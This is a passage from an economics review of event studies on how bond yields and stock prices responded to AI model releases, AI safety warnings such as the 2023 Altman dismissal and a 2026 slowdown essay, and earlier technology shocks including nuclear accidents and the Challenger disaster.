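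Each release can still surprise investors, but good and bad surprises should roughly balance. If the 17 encouraging releases each lowered yields by 15 basis points, the 13 disappointing ones should each have raised them by about 20. The suggestion that even the disappointing releases were mildly good news makes this problem worse, because it would mean that AI progress surprised investors in the same direction almost every time for three years.

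Three years is a short time to learn about a new technology, and investors who started with too low an estimate of AI progress could have been surprised in the same direction many times. Björkegren notes that the results are consistent with this. But stock market investors were enthusiastic about AI for most of the period, so it would be strange if bond investors kept underestimating it.

Bonds might also earn an extra return around releases because holding them then is risky, but known premiums of this kind are far too small to explain a ten-basis-point fall in yield. Such a fall raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%, while Andrews and Farboodi cite research that found a premium of about 0.03% on days with major scheduled economic announcements.

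### Open and closed models

Björkegren's longer list has 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones. The table shows his estimates for thirty-year bonds, in basis points, with a 15-day window.

| | After closed releases | After open releases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonds | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 |
| Inflation-protected bonds | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 |

The difference for ordinary bonds is 27 to 30 basis points (p < 0.01). Pooling the two groups gives an effect near zero, which would explain most of the puzzle about the total, because the two kinds of release would cancel out.

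Andrews and Farboodi also expanded their list with 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open during this period, and found much the same pattern. Yields still fell around encouraging releases, though less significantly, and changed little around disappointing ones.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a closed release lowers the yield by 15.5 basis points and an open one raises it by 13, the midpoints of Björkegren's ranges. His list is about half open, so the average would be a fall of 1.5 points. The longer list that Andrews and Farboodi used is only about a third open, so the average would be a fall of about 6.5 points. They also report results for the longer list only with the releases divided by forecasts, and each group mixes open and closed models. A result that "changes little" under this division is therefore not evidence against a difference between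 open and closed models.

The studies' findings conflict more directly on forecasts. Björkegren finds no consistent difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back. He also finds none between more and less capable models, or between Chinese and other open models. Of the characteristics he tested, only openness clearly mattered.

Björkegren suggests that open models could raise interest rates by letting many more firms build their own AI systems, for which they would need to borrow. Bond investors might also react because they think open models bring more growth or more danger. But several of the open releases were minor updates that few bond traders can have noticed, such as Google's Gemma 1.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

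Many releases of the two kinds also came within days of each other. OpenAI released its open model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. Meta released Llama 3.3 one day after OpenAI released o1. Nearly the same changes in yield then count towards both groups, so the estimated difference depends on the remaining dates, which number fewer than 47.

Dividing releases by openness doesn't solve the problem of predictability either. Traders can't know in advance how forecasters will react to a model, but they usually know whether it will be open. If yields reliably fell around closed releases and rose around open ones, traders could have profited from both patterns.

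### Workers, shareholders and savers

AI news could have lowered yields without making investors more pessimistic about growth. In Caleb Maresca's model, the people who determine the price of safe bonds gain little from AI-driven growth and may lose income from work, so they value safe payments more and yields fall.

According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20% in Maresca's model, and the effect on yields is negative but "muted" at every maturity. The model can therefore explain the direction of the fall in yields more easily than its total size of one or more percentage points.

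The share of income that Americans save has generally fallen since AI came to public attention and is near a historic low, according to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Horwich therefore finds no sign of the extra saving expected from people who fear for their incomes. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, also doubts that many people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. Together, these points are a problem for every explanation based on consumption, although the large investors who trade government bonds may not think like typical households.

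Andrews and Farboodi also found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly behaved as they did around placebo dates, even when the AI news was encouraging. If such news shifted wealth to shareholders, share prices should have risen. The test is weak because share prices are volatile and ordinary investors can't buy shares in some leading AI companies.

A related explanation starts from how much the rich save. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. The richer they get, the more they want to save. In the long run, the interest rate in his model is

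R = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth. With ρ at 4% and θW at 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth doubles, the rate falls to 1.3%. Workers need not lose, because wages rise in the model even as their share of income shrinks.

In Caballero's model, the interest rate rises while firms are building data centres, because they compete for funds, and ends up lower after the boom. Investors who expected this sequence would push short-term yields up and very long-term yields down. Andrews and Farboodi instead found that real yields fell at every maturity around encouraging releases, and fell most at short maturities.

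The economic data also look more like the effects of an AI investment boom than of where AI may eventually lead. Horwich reports that five large technology companies spent $200 billion on capital projects in 2024 and may approach $1 trillion by 2027, which pushes real interest rates up, though weaker housing investment has offset much of the effect. Wealthy Americans are also spending some of their stock market gains, which McKay estimates adds between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption each year.

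### Safer public debt

Yields can also fall because investors trust the government more. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron) points out that faster growth greatly improves the US government's budget. Tax revenue rises slightly faster than the economy, because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending responds much less, because Medicare spending depends mainly on how many people are old enough to qualify, and Congress sets much of the rest each year. The paper uses rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, in which spending changes by about eight cents for every dollar of revenue that growth adds or removes.

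They calculate that 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. Yields would fall by about 70 basis points, even though faster growth also raises the real interest rate in their calculation. (Elsewhere in the same article they give the fall as 101 basis points.)

This explanation is attractive because it needs only small changes in belief. On their figures, a release that lowers yields by ten basis points has to raise expected growth by only about 0.014 points. Thirty such releases would add about 0.4 points, a far more believable response to three years of AI progress than a loss of 1.47 points.

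A Treasury bond's payments are fixed, so better public finances can raise its price only by making default or high inflation less likely, or by making investors less nervous about them. Kung, Lustig and Paron find that expected inflation and the term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds, both fell around 17 AI releases. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to the term premium. Björkegren finds that ordinary yields fell more than inflation-protected ones after closed releases, which also fits this explanation because lower inflation raises the prices of inflation-protected bonds less.

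Other evidence counts against this explanation. If investors had come to see default as less likely, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of five-year contracts around releases. Five years may be too short to capture a budget improvement that takes decades, but five-year bond yields fell as well. The gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened around encouraging releases, as government debt became safer by comparison, but it widened around disappointing ones instead. Expected inflation fell at all maturities around disappointing releases, whereas under this explanation it should have risen.

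The government could also give away any windfall from AI. Kung, Lustig and Paron note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. Investors who remember this should expect only part of the windfall to reach bondholders.

### Insurance against an AI disaster

Investors may buy safe bonds because they fear an AI disaster that people would survive. Chen (2026) models this fear in *Hedging the Singularity*. AI agents wrote most of the model from his outline. In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary investors, so their own consumption falls by a quarter. They can't buy stakes in private AI companies, which would protect them, so they buy publicly traded AI shares. With a 1% annual chance of such an event, AI shares become about twice as expensive relative to their dividends as other shares.

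Chen studies shares and does not calculate bond yields, but his assumptions imply a large effect on them. He sets γ at 4, so an extra unit of consumption is worth about 3.2 times as much to people who have lost a quarter of theirs. Each extra percentage point in the annual chance of such a loss should then lower the yield on a safe bond by roughly 2.2 percentage points. A rise of only about 0.05 points in that chance, or one in 2,000, would lower the yield by ten basis points.

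Fear of this kind of disaster can therefore explain a fall in yields even if investors remain as confident in growth as before. It also explains why encouraging news about AI would have the largest effect, since a more capable system could displace more people. Thirty such changes would add about 1.4 percentage points to the annual chance of disaster, which is still a large total. The model also predicts that AI shares will gain on other shares when this fear grows, but Nvidia's share price showed no lasting reaction to encouraging releases.

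### Coincidence

Yields may have fallen around AI releases for reasons unrelated to AI. The controls for economic news, the comparisons with other calendars and the separate estimates for each period make a single coincidence an unlikely explanation. They are less effective at ruling out several smaller coincidences, a real possibility with so few releases. In 2025, every trading day fell within 30 trading days of at least one release, so that year had no days outside the 30-day windows to use for comparison.

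Some details fit coincidence better than a reaction to AI. Yields began to fall too early to be explained by most known cases of early access to a model. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual trading volume in government bonds around releases, although prices can respond to public news without much trading. Around encouraging releases, real yields fell most at short maturities, but beliefs about a distant transformation should mainly affect long-term bonds. Short-term yields depend heavily on what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do in the next year or two.

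The main evidence against coincidence is the link between yields and Metaculus forecasts, but this link holds over 15 days and not over 30, and Björkegren did not find it in his longer list. Among the AI-related explanations, safer public debt and fear of displacement require the smallest changes in belief, but the data contradict at least one prediction of each. The claims that investors lost faith in growth or stopped worrying about extinction are harder to accept because they require such large changes in belief.

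Data from 2026 could help more than new theories. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), thirty-year yields in May 2026 reached their highest level since 2007, partly because technology companies had borrowed so much to build AI infrastructure. This does not refute the earlier finding, since yields can rise over a year and still dip around releases, but it makes the models released in 2026 a good test. Researchers could use the same rules for choosing releases, the same 15-day window and the same regression as for the 2025 dates.

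## Checking the result against warnings and safety incidents

Researchers can also check Ceccarelli and Wang's finding about ChatGPT against a second event, ideally a warning or an accident that makes AI look more dangerous but no more useful. In their model, such news raises η, the extra danger AI brings to a badly managed firm, without changing expected productivity. Badly managed firms that use AI heavily should then lose value, as they did after ChatGPT's release, but well-managed heavy users should no longer gain. If they do gain, investors must have learned something besides the danger.

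### Sam Altman's dismissal

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. Ceccarelli and Wang argue that the episode drew attention to the dangers of AI without telling investors anything about its productivity. They repeat their regression for CAR[-1,+2], the cumulative abnormal return over the four trading days from 16 to 21 November.

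A firm with an ESG score one standard deviation higher had a CAR 0.47 percentage points higher (t = 2.4). The difference per ESG point was 0.33 percentage points among firms with lower AI exposure and 1.17 among highly exposed firms, and these two slopes also differ significantly (t = 2.3).

Their estimates also imply a difference in CAR between firms with high AI exposure and similar firms with lower exposure. The table gives this difference, in percentage points, for three ESG scores.

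| ESG score | ChatGPT's release | Altman's dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 (a tenth of firms score lower) | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| 4.9 (average) | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| 6.2 (a tenth of firms score higher) | +3.8 | +0.4 |

After ChatGPT's release, investors rewarded companies that used AI heavily and had average scores. Around the dismissal, they did not reward these companies, and even the best-managed heavy users gained almost nothing. The model predicts this pattern, but the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable because the ChatGPT window is three times as long.

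The t-statistics overstate the strength of the evidence. Cohn and colleagues' correction for standard errors clustered by industry would reduce both to about 1.1. Ceccarelli and Wang report no comparison with ordinary dates for this event. Cohn and colleagues' most careful five-day regressions had a false-alarm rate of 26%. If the same rate applies here and half of the false alarms have the predicted sign, a date with no relevant news has roughly a one-in-eight chance of seeming to confirm the ESG result.

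It is also unclear whether investors took the dismissal as news about safety. The board's statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" and did not mention safety. On 20 November Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Ceccarelli and Wang cite a Reuters report that researchers had warned the board about an AI breakthrough, but Reuters published it after Altman's return, when the event window had closed. Many commentators suspected a dispute about safety from the start, and investors may have agreed, but they had little evidence for it.

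Investors had clear commercial worries. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and was selling its models to business customers. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him. Any firm that had built products on OpenAI's models had to consider that OpenAI might collapse. The dismissal therefore changed beliefs about AI's usefulness as well as its danger.

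This does not fully explain the result. The sample excludes Microsoft and other software firms, and the loss of a supplier should hurt heavy users whatever their ESG scores. That loss would produce the difference between well-managed and badly managed firms only if the badly managed ones depended more on OpenAI or were slower to find a replacement. This is plausible, but Ceccarelli and Wang have no data on which firms used OpenAI's models.

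Daily estimates would help show whether the dismissal caused the gap between firms. OpenAI announced it about half an hour before the stock market closed on 17 November, so nearly half of the window came before the news. If the gap opened on 16 November, the dismissal can't have caused it. An estimate for 22 November, the trading day after the window, would be even more useful, because OpenAI agreed to take Altman back late on the night of 21 November. If investors had feared OpenAI's collapse, the agreement should have reassured them, and badly managed heavy users should have recovered that day. If investors had instead feared that OpenAI was careless about safety, the defeat of the board that had dismissed him should have worried them more.

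### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. He warned, among other things, that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. The essay was an explicit expert warning published while the stock market was closed, so the event date is clear.

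On Monday the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.6%, Nvidia 3.4% and the memory chipmaker Micron 5.3%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). But Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, reports that more stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Several software companies that had lost value earlier because investors feared AI competitors recovered, including Autodesk, which rose 7.8%, and Intuit, which rose 5.5%.

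The largest buyers of AI chips also did better than the firms that supply them. In morning trading Alphabet rose almost 2% and Microsoft 1.6%. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, quotes the analyst Gil Luria's explanation that if AI progress slows, the big cloud companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already have. This would save Microsoft money but reduce Nvidia's sales.

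Fear of lower spending therefore explains both the losses and the gains. Fear of a catastrophe explains the losses but not why investors would buy Microsoft stock. Fear of accidents at firms that use AI doesn't explain that either, since Microsoft uses AI heavily and sells it to others.

The rebound in AI shares also suggests that investors were mainly worried about spending. The Business Times' *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* (2026) reports that the fears vanished the following week, when Meta's personal assistant became popular and traders rushed back into AI shares. A popular assistant is good for computing demand but does not make a swarm of hostile agents less likely.

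The rise in cybersecurity shares is the best evidence that investors took the danger seriously. CrowdStrike rose 13.9% and Palo Alto Networks 13.1%, according to *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Investors who expected more AI-assisted attacks would buy shares in firms that sell protection. But these are also software firms, so their shares may have risen for the same reason as Autodesk's.

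Bond and option prices moved little. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from 4.96% to 4.98% after briefly touching 5%. If investors had changed only their estimate of extinction risk, that rise of two basis points would imply an extra 0.2% chance of extinction within ten years. But oil prices were also climbing, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that traders saw an 88% chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise that Wednesday. Both would push yields up, while an expectation of slower growth would pull them down. We can therefore infer almost nothing about extinction risk from the small net change.

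The VIX rose by nearly 8%, to 17.10, which means investors expected the S&P 500 to move by about 1.1% on a typical day instead of 1.0%. The VIX covers only the next 30 days, so a disaster six to twelve months away would barely affect it.

Other prices could separate the explanations better. The table shows what each fear should do to them if investors' other beliefs stay the same.

| Price | Lower AI spending | A disaster people survive | Extinction |
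|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of data-centre suppliers relative to their customers, adjusted for beta | Fall | Little change | Little change |
| Deep puts on a share index with at least a year to expiry, relative to ordinary puts | Little change | Rise | Little change |
| Long-term real yields | Fall | Fall | Rise |

The share prices on 14 September fit the first column. Testing the other two would require the prices of long-dated index options and inflation-protected bonds on 11 and 14 September. Cyber catastrophe bonds would test Amodei's warning more directly. Their owners lose money if insured losses from cyber attacks exceed a set amount, so falling chip sales could not easily explain a drop in the bonds' price.

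### Anthropic's training delay

Investors reacted very differently to another safety announcement from Amodei on 30 November 2026. He said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new model to develop its successors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Nvidia rose 1.4%, and the index of chipmakers that had fallen 5.9% on 14 September rose 2.7%.

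The contrast fits the spending explanation, because a short delay at one company threatens chip sales far less than an industry-wide slowdown. But it doesn't show that investors reward caution. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, mentions the view that the safety measures increased trust in Anthropic, but also notes that the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the previous week, which seems to have attracted bargain hunters. Cybersecurity shares jumped the same day, after Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. That news may also have helped Anthropic's shares by suggesting that its models are very capable.

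No one can calculate a reliable abnormal return for Anthropic on that day. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026), which left only six closing prices before the announcement, far too few to estimate a beta. The shares had also risen about 11% on the previous trading day, so a rise of 16% was less unusual than it would be for an established company.

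### When AI threatens a firm's business

In February 2026 investors sold shares because they feared that AI would work too well. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay by Citrini Research, described a scenario in which AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. The essay unsettled the stock market on Monday 23 February. At about the same time, Anthropic promoted its AI tools for modernising software written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. Shares in IBM, which earns money from such systems, had their steepest daily fall since 2000.

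Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied the reaction of 31 firms. Eight companies that maintain or modernise old software, including IBM and Accenture, had an average CAR[-1,+1] of −6.4% around 24 February, relative to a group of large software and infrastructure firms. But their average CAR[0,+1] was only −0.9%, so about 5.5 points of the fall came on 23 February, the day before Gong's event date. Gong chose 24 February because Reuters reported IBM's fall that day, which Gong treated as the market confirming the news. As with DeepSeek R1, this dates the event by the price change that the event is supposed to explain.

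Most of the fall came on the 23rd, so Gong's estimate also can't separate the effect of Anthropic's announcement from that of the essay. The results for 16 banks, insurers and payment companies suggest that the essay, or some other news, mattered. Gong expected these firms to lose less than the software vendors and perhaps to gain, since cheaper modernisation would lower their costs. But their shares fell 2.6% relative to the same benchmark, all of it on 23 February. Fear of a recession would explain that fall better than the prospect of cheaper COBOL modernisation.

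Neither event tests whether investors fear AI accidents. Investors who sold IBM shares had come to think that AI was more useful and would hurt IBM. Such dates could still help check Ceccarelli and Wang's result. If badly managed firms with high AI exposure also did worse than well-managed ones on 23 February, their losses after ChatGPT's release might reflect investors' fear of competition rather than accidents.

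### What a good second event needs

A good second event has to change beliefs about danger while leaving beliefs about usefulness and the pace of development roughly the same. Warnings from AI developers rarely do this, because a model dangerous enough to justify a warning is usually also very capable, and the proposed remedy is often to slow development, which affects everyone who sells chips or competes with AI.

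An accident at a company that uses AI would be a closer test. Suppose a large retailer discloses that its AI assistant has leaked customers' records. A researcher could exclude the retailer and its software supplier, then test whether other heavy users of AI lost value, especially the badly managed ones. She should also check whether well-managed heavy users gained, or whether the share prices of chipmakers and their customers moved in opposite directions. Either result would suggest that investors had learned something besides the danger.

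The accident must also come as a surprise, and investors must learn within the window that AI caused it. No rescue, reversal or major economic news should arrive during those days. The harm must fit the researcher's measure of good management. For example, a privacy score is relevant to a leak of customer records, but not to a warning about human extinction.

Even a suitable event would probably not be enough on its own. If the corrected t-statistic for Altman's dismissal is about 1.1, it would take about four independent events with effects of the same size and precision to bring the combined t-statistic above 2. The researcher should choose the events by a rule that does not depend on prices, such as including every accident in a public database above a certain cost, and use the same regression and window for all of them.

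## What studies of earlier technologies found

Researchers can often compare what investors feared about an older technology with what happened later. They can rarely do this for AI, because most of the dangers it might bring have not happened. Event studies of older technologies have worked best on narrow questions with a definite answer, such as which company made a faulty part.

### The hydrogen bomb's fuel

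In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. He wanted to know what fuel the new hydrogen bomb used, but a colleague who knew refused to tell him. Alchian looked up the companies that produced the likely materials and compared their share prices. Lithium Corporation of America stood out. He circulated a memo that correctly named lithium, and RAND's management told him to withdraw it.

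The memo is lost, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructed its analysis using share prices around the first American test of a lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb, on 1 March 1954. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 48% in just over three weeks and ended March up 28%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average rose about 3% that month, and the three other metal producers in the comparison returned between −5% and 20%. Lithium Corporation's shares were up 24% by 12 March, two days before the *New York Times* reported that the United States had set off a hydrogen bomb.

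But the secret was not well kept. On 28 January the *Wall Street Journal* had called lithium the key to a new hydrogen bomb and named Lithium Corporation as one of three producers. The shares gained 73% in the two months before the test. Newhard suggests that insiders may have been trading, but some buyers may have been acting on the newspaper report. Demand for lithium in greases and ceramics was also growing, and the company's profit for the first half of 1954 almost doubled from a year earlier.

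It would be hard to show with a formal test that the 28% rise in Lithium Corporation's shares in March was unusual, because they had risen 34% in November and 49% in January. Newhard also leaves out Foote Mineral, another listed lithium producer, because it made a different lithium product. Foote's share price could have helped show whether investors were betting on lithium or on one company.

Alchian's account doesn't fit the records either. He remembered the price rising to about $13 by December, before the test, but it ended 1953 at $5.125 and didn't reach $13 until March 1954. The reconstruction therefore supports his conclusion better than it supports his memory of when the price rose. His question was also easy to answer from share prices, because he only had to rank a handful of materials, not estimate how much the news was worth.

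### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Four large companies had built or serviced the shuttle, and at first nobody announced which of them, if any, was to blame. In June a presidential commission blamed the seals in the booster rockets made by Morton Thiokol.

Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, found that Morton Thiokol's shares had fallen far more than the others by the close on the day of the crash. The table is based on their data. The first three rows give the change since 11:30 a.m., and the last gives the return for the whole day.

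| Time | Morton Thiokol | Lockheed | Martin Marietta | Rockwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | Trading halted | −5.8% | −3.2% | −5.8% |
| 12:36 p.m. | −6.0% | −4.8% | −8.1% | −1.8% |
| 1:00 p.m. | −7.7% | −4.8% | −6.7% | −4.3% |
| Whole day | −11.9% | −2.1% | −3.3% | −2.5% |

Maloney and Mulherin write that investors seem to have blamed Morton Thiokol within an hour. The evidence is that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in its stock 13 minutes after the crash because sellers far outnumbered buyers. Prices took longer to reflect this. At 12:36 p.m., Martin Marietta, which made the external fuel tank, had lost more than Morton Thiokol, so a researcher using a one-hour window could have blamed the wrong company.

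Morton Thiokol also depended more on NASA, which provided 18% of its sales, compared with 9% to 12% at the other three. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that a delay to the shuttle programme should therefore have lowered its share price by about 4.5%, much less than the actual fall of 12%.

They also compare the $200 million fall in its market value with what the accident eventually cost. Their total is $207 million: $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, a $10 million penalty, $40 million in lost profit on repairs, and $150 million in lost profit on a later contract that the company stopped bidding for. The close match depends on an assumed 10% profit margin, which affects the two largest items. With a 5% margin, the total would be $112 million.

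Nobody has found out how the information reached the market. Engineers at Morton Thiokol had warned against launching in cold weather, but the records show no trades by the company's senior insiders that day. Together, the people who sold in the minutes before the halt avoided losses of only about $114,000.

Investors guessing at random among the four suspects would have picked the right company one time in four. A similar result after the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States makes luck less likely. Bouzzine (2021), in *The Shareholder Value Effect of System Overloads*, found that investors marked down the shares of the responsible utility, FirstEnergy, within two trading days, while the official commission took almost eight months to name it. But researchers are probably more likely to write about cases in which investors guessed correctly.

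### Three nuclear accidents

A nuclear accident is closer to the AI case because it can change investors' estimate of how dangerous a whole technology is. Researchers can measure each utility's exposure by the share of its electricity that comes from nuclear power.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, studied 83 electric utilities. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents*, reports that they found the average utility lost 4% over five weeks, while those with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power lost 6.6%. Utilities with reactors from the company that had built Three Mile Island lost 6.9%, hardly more than other nuclear utilities, so investors evidently did not see the accident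 as a problem with one manufacturer.

The Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union exploded on 26 April 1986. Its design differed from that of almost every American reactor, so the accident revealed little about the safety of American plants. Yet shares of the 99 US utilities in Aktar's sample fell by an average of 2.1% over about three days, roughly twice as much as his sample fell in the first days after Three Mile Island. Shares of utilities without nuclear power lost almost no value.

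An earlier study of Chernobyl, by Kalra, Henderson and Raines, found, surprisingly, that utilities with a little nuclear power lost more than those with a lot. Aktar explains this by looking at what the companies were building. Utilities with reactors under construction lost 4.5%, and those already in dispute with regulators lost 5.6%, while those that got more than 40% of their power from existing reactors lost only 2.6%. United Illuminating, which was only 8% nuclear but had a large stake in the unfinished Seabrook plant, was among the hardest hit. A measure of AI exposure based on what firms already do could similarly miss the firms with the most ambitious plans.

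The studies disagree about how long such losses last. In *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983) compared the 60 weeks before the accident with the 60 weeks after it and found no lasting effect on other utilities, nuclear or not. General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, had a CAR of −87% at the end of the period, but even this loss was not statistically significant once they allowed the company's beta to change.

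That result mostly shows how little a long window can detect. The owner's weekly returns after the accident had a standard deviation of about 8%, which grows to about 60 points over 60 weeks, so even −87% is less than 1.5 standard deviations from zero. For the portfolio of nuclear utilities, the 60-week standard deviation is about 16 points. A loss of 6.6% would be too small to detect, so Chen and colleagues' result does not contradict the five-week result.

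According to Aktar's summary, *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) found that bond investors also reacted to the accident. They demanded a higher return on the bonds of all electric utilities, and the increase was much larger for utilities with nuclear plants.

The third accident began on Friday 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy stocks* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) measured average CARs in the four countries that produced the most nuclear power.

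| Country | Nuclear firms, 14–18 March | Nuclear firms, 21 March–15 April | Alternative energy firms, 14–18 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −9.9% | −15.3% | +3.2% |
| Germany | −6.4% | +1.2% | +39.6% |
| France | −6.3% | +3.7% | +13.4% |
| United States | −3.2% | +1.3% | −0.5% |

Japan was the only country where the losses clearly continued after the first week. Much of the Japanese average comes from Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the damaged plant. Without it, the losses were 3.0% in the first week and a statistically insignificant 8.9% in the next four weeks. The European figures cover only two German nuclear firms, one French nuclear firm and one French alternative energy firm.

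Ferstl and colleagues drop days on which other news affected a company. That news included the Green Party's victory in a German state election on 27 March, which lifted solar shares. But the Fukushima accident probably helped the Greens win, so leaving out those days may remove part of the accident's effect.

### Fear of accidents or fear of regulation

After a nuclear accident, shareholders may fear that their own company's plant will fail, or that the government will make every plant more expensive to run. Both fears lower the same share prices, and researchers have tried to separate their effects in three ways.

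If investors feared an accident, companies with reactors near cities should have lost more. Aktar tested this using the number of people living within ten miles of each company's reactors. After Three Mile Island, each additional 100,000 people was associated with a further loss of about 0.7 percentage points, although this is significant only at the 10% level. After Chernobyl, the further loss was about 0.1 points and could easily be due to chance. Aktar suggests the effect shrank because by 1986 investors expected regulators to treat all plants equally harshly. But the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, so the effect may not have shrunk.

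The losses at companies with unfinished reactors are better evidence that investors feared regulation. A reactor without fuel can't melt down, but regulators can delay its licence or refuse to let its owner recover the cost from customers. That fear was reasonable, because by the time Bowen and colleagues published their study, utilities had cancelled several planned reactors and regulators had tightened the safety rules.

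A third approach compares countries whose governments reacted differently. After Fukushima, Germany immediately shut down almost half of its reactors for safety checks and suspended a plan to extend the lives of others. Betzer, Doumet and Rinne (2011), in *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth*, found that wealth moved from nuclear to renewable energy companies in Germany. In the 2013 version, they conclude that the policy, not the disaster itself, affected shareholders.

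The small American reaction fits that conclusion, but France's nuclear company lost as much in the first week as the German ones, even though France announced no comparable shutdown. The timing of the German losses doesn't show whether the accident or the policy response caused them, because the German government announced its review on 14 March, the first trading day after the accident.

In Japan, *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices* reports that shares in utilities with nuclear plants fell more than shares in other utilities, but investors did not seem to care whether a company used the same type of reactor as Fukushima. This again suggests that they were worried about nuclear power in general or how the government would treat it. However, *Environmental Disclosure and the Cost of Capital* examined a large sample of Japanese firms and found that uncertainty about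 energy shortages raised the return investors required more than the prospect of regulation did.

Laws that limit liability make the fear of accidents harder to detect in share prices. At the time of Three Mile Island, the US Price-Anderson Act capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Harm to the public beyond that amount would not have cost shareholders anything directly. Share prices could therefore have fallen only mildly even if investors believed that a terrible accident had become much more likely.

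### Technologies that spread slowly

Unlike an accident, the arrival of a general-purpose technology may not have a specific date. Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic (1999), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that investors learned in the early 1970s that computing would transform business. US share prices fell sharply in 1973 and 1974 and stayed low relative to the size of the economy for about a decade. In their account, the market fell despite the good news about technology because investors expected new firms, which were not yet listed, to make the best use of computers.

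Investors' fear that a firm will be replaced can lower its share price long before that happens. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year and investors require a return of 8%. The firm is worth $125 million if they expect the earnings to last forever, but about $75 million if they learn that a competitor will put it out of business in 12 years. Its value falls by about 40% as soon as they learn this, although its earnings won't change until the firm closes.

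Bart Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) tested this account by comparing industries. In 1973 and 1974, share prices fell most in the industries that later invested most in information technology, as one would expect if investors had foreseen which established firms were vulnerable. Share prices did not fall more in the industries that used the most energy, which is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, the oil crisis that began in October 1973.

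This is not an event study in the usual sense, although the comparison between industries is helpful. Intel introduced its first microprocessor in November 1971, more than a year before the market began to fall, and nobody has identified a day on which investors learned what it meant. A researcher who studied the weeks around the launch would probably have concluded that investors didn't care. Inflation, recession and the end of fixed exchange rates also came in the same few years.

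In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explain why a technology's effect on share prices can change as it spreads. At first only a few small firms use it, and its failure would barely affect the rest of the economy, so investors can diversify the risk away. They may value these firms highly because the technology could turn out to be extremely productive. As evidence of its productivity grows, wider adoption becomes more likely. Everyone's income then depends on how well it works, so investors can no longer diversify the risk away and require a higher return for bearing it. Share prices can fall at this stage even if the technology keeps improving. Investors could not have predicted the fall, although in hindsight the rise and fall look like a bubble.

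Pástor and Veronesi find this pattern in American railway shares before 1861 and in technology shares between 1992 and 2005. In both cases betas rose as the technology spread. If AI was still a small part of the economy when ChatGPT was released in 2022 and had become a large one by 2026, a fear that barely raised the return investors required then could raise it much more after a release in 2026.

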